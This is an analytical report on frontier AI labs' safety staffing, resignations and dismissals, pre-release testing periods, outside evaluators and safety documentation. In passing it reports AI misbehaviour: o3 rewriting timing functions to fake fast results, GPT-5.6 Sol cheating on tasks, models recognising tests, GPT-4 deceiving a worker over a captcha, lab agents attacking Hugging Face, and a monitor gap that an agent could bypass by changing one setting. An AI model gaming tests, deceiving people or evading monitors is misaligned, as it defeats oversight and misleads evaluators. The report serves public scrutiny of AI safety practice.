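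The best-known figure for the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He said that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". His doubts began before the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and they were confirmed when three board members who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats after Altman's return. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

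Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the estimate, and he could only guess that his former colleagues shared his reasons. But his numbers fit the other evidence. His figure of 30 is near the middle of the 22 to 36 implied by Rohin Shah's comparison with Google DeepMind for the end of 2023, and the outside estimate of September 2025 was 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI. The person who compiled that estimate may have known Kokotajlo's figure, and the definitions differ, so the match is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not rebuild the group.

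Goldman notes that the estimate covers only people concerned with future systems, not those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered fears that AI threatened humanity overblown and thought AGI was decades away, so on their view OpenAI had lost little. That view is much harder to defend now that AI systems do a good part of their developers' research.

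### Comparison with ordinary turnover

AI researchers change jobs often, so some of those 14 people would have left anyway. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 64 percent at Meta, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic. If OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left at the company's average rate, about four of the 30 would have gone in eight months, or seven or eight at twice that rate.

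Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but anger about resources may not explain all of it. Superalignment researchers lost both their leaders and their team in the same week, which would shrink any research group. Some may have left simply to keep working with people they admired.

Half of xAI's founding members had also left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). The two most recent to leave, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells, though Elon Musk suggested that the decision had been his. A group can evidently lose half its members without a public quarrel over safety. But half of xAI's founders left over more than two and a half years, while nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left in eight months.

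### Exit agreements and shares

Sutskever's kind words are also hard to interpret because of OpenAI's exit terms at the time. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised for the clause that put vested shares at risk and said the company had never taken any back. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

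We can therefore infer very little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before then. They had the same financial reason to say nothing whether they thought safety was badly understaffed or were perfectly satisfied. The terms did not stop everyone, since Leike criticised the company before it dropped them, but we can't tell how many people they did stop. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. People who left Anthropic criticised it publicly less than people who left OpenAI did, and part of that difference could come from what they felt free to say.

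Even without such a clause, shares discourage criticism. An employee who resigns gives up whatever has not yet vested, and a former employee who still holds stock loses money if the criticism lowers the company's value. Wealth can also make people bolder. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that some online readers of a later resignation essay said such writers should disclose how much stock they had kept and sold. These readers suspected that the writers spoke up only once their money was safe. A researcher who waits for shares to vest before speaking may still be telling the truth, but the public may not hear the criticism until a year or more after the events that prompted it.

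### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, hoping to study poetry. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company. He described pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not mention a shortage of researchers or chips.

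Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI to Facebook. According to Tech Brew, she argued that users had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules about how it treated them. OpenAI said it would label the ads and not let them influence answers. Hiring more alignment researchers would not have addressed her objection. Her argument supports the theory that commitment falls as revenue grows, but it was a prediction, and the harm she predicted was to users' privacy and trust.

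News reports grouped the two resignations together because they came days apart. They have little else in common, and neither person reported a cut to safety staff or compute.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. More than 100 million people saw his posts on X, in which he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Of his three years at the two labs, Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at Anthropic.

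*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His departure took one person away from capability work and left the safety headcount unchanged.

Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must cut corners in overseeing its models. He also said that models were getting harder to monitor and now routinely recognised when someone was testing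 them.

That makes his departure weak evidence of a fall in Anthropic's safety resourcing, and he didn't claim there had been one. If Anthropic had doubled its safety budget, the race would have continued and he would probably still have left. Self-interest is an unlikely motive, because he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but they probably didn't shape what he said, since he criticised both companies equally.

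The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more informative about resources. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger knows the work and was criticising his current employer, but he was describing what is needed, so his statement is compatible with a large and growing safety team. He and Coxon seem to have agreed on most of the facts, but only Coxon left, so a resignation is a poor measure of how worried a lab's employees are.

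By early October, Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the idea.

### David Robinson

David Robinson, a more experienced safety employee, left OpenAI that month. According to 凤凰网, he had led the safety team's transparency work and the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After three and a half years he was, by his own account, one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, and he probably knew as much as almost anyone outside management about how it prepared a release.

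Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response, a method it calls "iterative deployment". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was the attack on Hugging Face. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that his warning also applied to the other leading AI companies.

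Robinson wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the company's sprint "from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

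His complaint was mainly about time and culture, so doubling the safety staff while keeping the same launch dates would probably not have satisfied him. But his remedy would be expensive, because people must design, test and maintain each layer of protection, and a slow schedule costs revenue. By his account, OpenAI's safety resources were far too small for the danger, whether or not they were growing. That same week, however, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, which suggests that the company did not always hurry.

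### Three dismissals

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe it.

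Each of the three gave a different account:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he wrote, was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it.
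- Balesni had been working across the company on its commitment to keep advanced models possible to monitor. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter published on 8 October, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking to The Information concerns about the monitoring of the company's Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

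These three were dismissed, so they don't belong among the people who left because they had lost confidence in OpenAI. The known facts fit both accounts of the dismissals. People who work with outside auditors handle more confidential material than most employees, so they have more chances to break the rules, but a company that wanted less scrutiny would also have a reason to remove them. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought OpenAI had published too little, because whether the dismissals were justified depends on the kind of information involved, 凤凰网 reports.

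In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, The Information reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers, and that a memo he sent to the board about weak security had also counted against him.

Whatever the reasons for them, the 2026 dismissals could affect safety resourcing in a way that headcounts would not show. An outside evaluator such as METR depends on employees who will answer awkward questions. If they now check every answer with a lawyer, METR will learn less from the same number of days inside the company. The three people dismissed feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access or end its work. That would make their account more credible, whereas OpenAI's would gain credibility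 if it maintained or widened METR's access.

### How the stated reasons bear on resourcing

| Stated reason | Who gave it | Would doubling safety resources have kept them? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost confidence in how the lab treated safety | Leike, Kokotajlo, Robinson | Leike probably; Kokotajlo perhaps; Robinson only with slower launches |
| Opposed a race between private companies to build superintelligence | Coxon | Probably not |
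| Objected to advertising | Hitzig | No |
| Felt a wider conflict between values and work | Sharma | Unclear |
| Wanted different work or their own company | Anthropic's founders, Schulman | Perhaps some of the founders; not Schulman |
| Dismissed | Korbak, Balesni, Wang | Does not apply |

The last column is a judgment based on what these people said in public, and people seldom leave a job for one reason. Still, Leike is the only person in the table who complained of a specific shortage while leading the affected team. William Saunders's testimony to the Senate suggests that others in the 2024 wave felt the same. The evidence that departures reflected poor resourcing is therefore fairly strong for OpenAI's long-range research in 2023 and 2024, weak for OpenAI since then, and weaker still for Anthropic.

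The growing number of public resignations does not by itself show that conditions have got worse, because larger companies have more people who leave. At the retention rate SignalFire found, Anthropic would lose about one employee in ten each year, or roughly 500 of the 5,000 it had in June 2026. A few letters expressing alarm don't show what the other leavers thought, and reporters now give such letters far more attention than they did in 2021. A better measure would be the yearly share of departing safety staff who cite a lack of resources. The labs could collect this figure in exit interviews, but no frontier lab is known to publish it.

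### Moves between labs

Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI to lead Preparedness. Such moves change each lab's safety staff but not the industry's total. If two labs have 30 safety researchers each and 14 move from one to the other, someone who follows only the first lab would see nearly half its safety researchers leave, even though the two labs still employ 60 between them.

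How much such a move matters depends on the researcher's work. A researcher who publishes a better way to detect deception helps every lab, wherever they work. But only people with access to a new model can test it before its release, so 44 researchers at one company can't check what its rival is about to launch. Kokotajlo now works outside the labs, running the AI Futures Project. He can still influence policy, but he can't take part in a lab's internal meetings to object to a release date.

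Researchers who prefer cautious employers will tend to gather at the lab they trust most. Safety's share of that lab's resources then rises without its management deciding to spend more, and the lab they trust least has fewer people who can find the faults in its models.

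## How long models were tested before release

The time safety researchers have with a new model before launch limits how many of its faults they can find, however many researchers a lab employs. OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but one week for the main risk tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Since then, the published periods for outside testers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have mostly ranged from three days to three weeks, with no clear trend. Over the same years, outsiders tested more models and got deeper access to them.

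### The known testing times

Labs rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, so most figures with dates are for outside testers. Besides METR, these testers include Apollo Research, which tests for deception; SecureBio, which tests for biological risks; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Many of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude compiled and a person spot-checked, so some entries may be wrong. A dash means no public figure is known.

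| Model | Date | Internal testers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to 6 months | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | — | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 week for catastrophic-risk tests | About 10 weeks of red-teaming before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | — | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | — | METR: 7 days |
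| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | — | METR: about 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | "Days" | "Days" for some; 2 to 3 weeks for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | — | UK AISI and Apollo: under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | — | METR: 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | — | UK AISI: 8 days; CAISI: 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | UK AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: 1 week |
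| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | — | SecureBio: 8 days |

The claim that testing fell "from months to days" compares later models with GPT-4, which is an unusual starting point. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, when it had little to lose from a long delay. Most of the fall in OpenAI's testing time also seems to have happened by the spring of 2024, a year before it became news.

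The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that labs often allow far less. The periods in the table since the code was published are at most half that long, though the table is incomplete and labs may have given some testers longer without disclosing it.

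### The week before GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that staff squeezed the safety tests into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

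A member of the Preparedness team gave a milder account, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he and the company's leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. That plan made the short week less dangerous than it sounds, because OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a somewhat weaker product instead of cancelling the launch.

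OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which had to interpret the test results, also had little time, and a hurried group may miss the significance of a correct result. The team member said his colleagues had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

The single week covers only the tests under the Preparedness Framework. Outside red-teamers began testing early snapshots of GPT-4o in March, about ten weeks before release.

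### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months after that promise of more time became public, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The sources attributed the change to competition. A person testing o3, which OpenAI released a few days after the report, said safety testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the new pace "a recipe for disaster" (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*).

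Some complaints were about which tests OpenAI ran. Testers can estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by training it further on specialist material, such as biology papers, and then measuring how dangerous it has become. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the newspaper found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result of this kind for GPT-4o and none for any newer model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. More testing time alone would not have fixed this, because OpenAI would also have had to pay for the work.

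OpenAI later ran the harder test on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible and spending several weeks getting outside assessors to criticise the method, which OpenAI then changed. The case for running this test was unusually strong because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it in the same way.

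A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions saved before development was finished, rather than the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders can't check whether that is true in general. METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, but OpenAI said in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final candidates.

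Longer testing can widen the gap between the version of a model that is tested and the one that is released. If a lab keeps improving a model until release, testers who start 20 business days before launch start on an older version, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that it may differ too much from the one the public gets. A lab can address this by testing the early version at length and repeating the quick tests on the final one.

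Some outside testers had weeks rather than days to test o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access for any outside tester was more than two weeks, and METR said its own work took three. METR still considered this "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had tried the model only with simple supporting software and expected that more effort would have produced better performance.

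METR tested o3 for three weeks. It caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, The Decoder reported. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it replaced the functions that measured time so that the program appeared to finish almost at once.

The newspaper's eight sources were all anonymous, and the published lengths of METR's testing periods suggest that the sources may have described the worst cases. Even so, OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become shorter, but argued that it had become more efficient.

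### What automation can shorten

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. There appears to be no published estimate of how much time automation saved.

The reply is plausible for many tests. To check whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a lab can send it thousands of differently worded requests and have another model grade the answers. With more chips, the same test finishes sooner. An expert red-teamer tries an approach, reads the response, guesses at the weakness behind it and tries again. A lab can hire more experts to pursue several lines of inquiry at once, but each line still proceeds one step at a time. In a human trial, people without training attempt a task with and without the model's help, and the researchers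 have to wait for them to finish.

In a hypothetical case, full testing takes 26 weeks, with 20 spent on tests that software could run and six on work by people. Automation that made the software tests ten times faster would cut the total to eight weeks, and even instantaneous tests would leave six. A lab that allowed only two weeks would have to hire more people, start them on an earlier version of the model, or drop some of their work. Automation could therefore explain a large cut in testing time without explaining all of it.

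People also have to interpret automated results. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

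Outside evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. They can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but they seldom have time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat one that failed. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

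The best-known example of the value of longer testing is GPT-4. An anonymous person familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The claim rests on that person's recollection alone, and the published accounts don't identify the capabilities. Later models don't necessarily need two months, because once testers know about a danger, they can write a test for it and run it on the first day of testing the next model. They need the extra time again when a model can do something dangerous that nobody has thought to test for, which is more likely after a large jump in ability than after a minor update.

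### One long test or ten short ones

Labs now launch models much more often, as Mark Chen's memo acknowledged, which further complicates the comparison. If a lab tested one model for 26 weeks in one year and ten models for two weeks each in a later year, testing time per model would fall from 26 weeks to two, but the total across all models would fall only from 26 weeks to 20.

| | One release | Ten releases | Change |
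|---|---|---|---|
| Testing per model | 26 weeks | 2 weeks | 13 times less |
| Testing in the year | 26 weeks | 20 weeks | 23 percent less |

Suppose a dangerous capability takes nine weeks of searching to find, much as the GPT-4 tester described. If the models are so different that testers must start again with each one, they find the capability in the single release but miss it in all ten of the others. Testing time per model is then the figure that matters. If the models are similar enough for testers to continue where they left off, they find the capability during the fifth release. The yearly total is then a better guide to how much they learn, but the lab has already released four models with the capability.

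The yearly total is also the better measure of what testing costs the lab and how busy its safety staff are, although it leaves out some of the work. Each release also requires the team to interpret the results and decide whether to launch. If each decision takes half a week, the team spends five weeks on decisions in the later year, with ten releases, and half a week in the earlier year, with one.

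### More outside testers, with deeper access

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one report published in 2023 on models that METR tested in partnership with their developers, three in 2024 and six in 2025. These are publication dates, and some reports came out well after the model's release. The one on GPT-4o appeared almost three months later. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested that model before its release in October 2024. They also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release that December. NIST, the US standards agency, says only that they had access to o1 for "a limited period".

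Outside testers have also been given more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. A tester who can read that reasoning may notice in an hour that a model is deliberately underperforming, which might take weeks to infer from its answers alone. Anthropic has given both government institutes several early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and has continued their access as it develops new ones. This work happens between launches, so it isn't included in a count of testing days before release.

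The labs still control the terms of outside testing. Outside testers sign confidentiality agreements with OpenAI and need its written approval before they publish findings based on an unreleased model. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

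In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time the institute had missed a major model. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Testing before internal use

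A model can do damage before its developer releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal tests, so even six months of testing before a public launch could have come too late. A lab may also build a model only for its own research, in which case there is no launch to prompt an outside evaluation.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the labs, with access like that of employees. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid them by changing a single setting. METR considered some of the weaknesses very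 hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Work inside a company can therefore be as constrained as testing a model before launch. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have since promised to host such evaluators, Amodei on a continuing basis. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous access at all the leading developers, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

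They also want evaluators to test models during training, because a fault may become harder to see by the end. In one part of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A model might later stop making such remarks while still recognising tests, and someone who saw only the finished version would not know about the change. These tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, and developers have much less commercial reason to keep them short.

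Some outside review now happens after a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed a version of the company's sabotage risk report for the model that was dated six days later. Such a review can still lead the lab to add safeguards or restrict the model, but only after customers have started using it.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour, and traditional testing before release does not give them that access.

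## Late, missing and longer safety documentation

Most people can judge a lab's testing only by what the lab writes about it. Labs write far more than they did in 2023, and Anthropic now also publishes reports that cover the risks from all its models together. But in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Google released several important models weeks before publishing their safety documents, or without publishing any. Laws in California and the European Union have since made some of this previously voluntary documentation compulsory.

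### From the GPT-4 card to the risk report

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and other researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" of a page or two with each model, giving its intended uses, limits and test results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. In it, OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from the model, and printed answers from before and after safety training. In one test, the model got a freelance worker to solve a captcha by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition as well as safety.

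Anthropic's documents show how much the practice has grown since. The page counts for its cards are approximate.

| Document | Date | Pages | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 model card | July 2023 | Under 20 | Tests for bias, honesty and harmful answers |
| Claude 3 model card | March 2024 | 40 | Tests for dangerous capabilities under the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Claude 4 system card | May 2025 | 120 | Tests for deception and blackmail by the model itself |
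| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | February 2026 | 210 | More study of the model's internal workings |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | 100 | Safeguards, and an overall rating for each catastrophic risk |
| Risk Report | August 2026 | 186 | An unreleased model more capable than any on sale |

Some of this growth would have happened even if a lab had become no more diligent, because more capable models have more risks to check for. Claude 2, for example, couldn't carry out a long research project, so nobody needed to check whether it would quietly sabotage one.

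A system card covers one model at its release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all the company's models, including those used only by its own staff, and also assesses its safeguards. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months. As a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed that summer's models in October 2025. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

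The August edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in this edition Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also described Model 2, which it had no plans to release. A card comes out only with a product, so under the older practice the public would have had no document about Model 2.

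### Cards that came late or not at all

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; fuller version 28 April | 22 days; 34 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | — |

The longest of these delays, for GPT-4o, drew the least attention. OpenAI was also late to publish the card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It first sold the tool to subscribers paying $200 a month, and published the card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests before the first launch, so only publication was delayed. But customers had been using the tool for more than three weeks when OpenAI warned in the card that its models were "on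 the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release that it had already tested, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, however, anyone could use the model for free. The six-page card Google published on 16 April gave no results from tests under its own safety framework. Google later disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, meaning that a successor might reach the dangerous level within months.

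Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August 2025 of breaking its international safety commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

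OpenAI had a different explanation for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", so there would be no separate system card. Safety chief Johannes Heidecke added that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. This argument is fair for dangers that grow with capability, because tests of a stronger model give an upper limit. It is weaker for a model's behaviour, which depends on how the lab trained it. That spring, misalignment researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o after his team trained both on insecure code.

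### What the labs had promised

In July 2023, as part of a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations they had carried out. Only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" were in scope, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 listed as examples of that frontier.

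Whether OpenAI broke this promise with GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" means. If it means the frontier in July 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report, because it was clearly better than the GPT-4 of that time. If it means the frontier when each model is released, GPT-4.1 didn't need one, because OpenAI already sold stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a report on either reading, since Google launched it as the best model available. But the companies had set no deadline, so Google could say that a report published three weeks after launch still kept the promise.

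The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are looser about publication. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to "provide public transparency" on how they were doing so, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They did not promise a card for each model, let alone by a certain date. The parliamentarians therefore had a stronger case about the purpose of the commitments than about their wording, since a safety report is of little use to a buyer if it appears a month after the purchase.

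OpenAI does not seem to have repeated the omission with its main models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns labs' cards into trading cods so that readers can compare models and spot gaps, has an entry for each numbered model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, though this doesn't show that every card was on time. Omissions at other labs went beyond a delay of some weeks. For example, xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card.

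At least one safety document of 2026 also came out after its model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, but had announced that it would publish the separate sabotage report "shortly after the launch". The delay was short, but users would want a report on whether a model might sabotage their work on the day it launches.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the nearest thing to a consistent measure over several years. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. The indicators cover the data, labour, compute and other resources that go into a model; its properties and tests; and its use and effects after release.

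| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | — | — | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

All four frontier labs with earlier scores scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Over the whole period, Anthropic's score rose ten points, Google's stayed roughly level, and OpenAI's and Meta's fell sharply. Wan and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI went from the two most open of the six companies scored in every edition to the two least open.

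The fall in the average overstates the change, because the group of companies scored was different. The nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 points to 49, while four newcomers averaged 22. The index team also rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information, although some companies did withdraw information.

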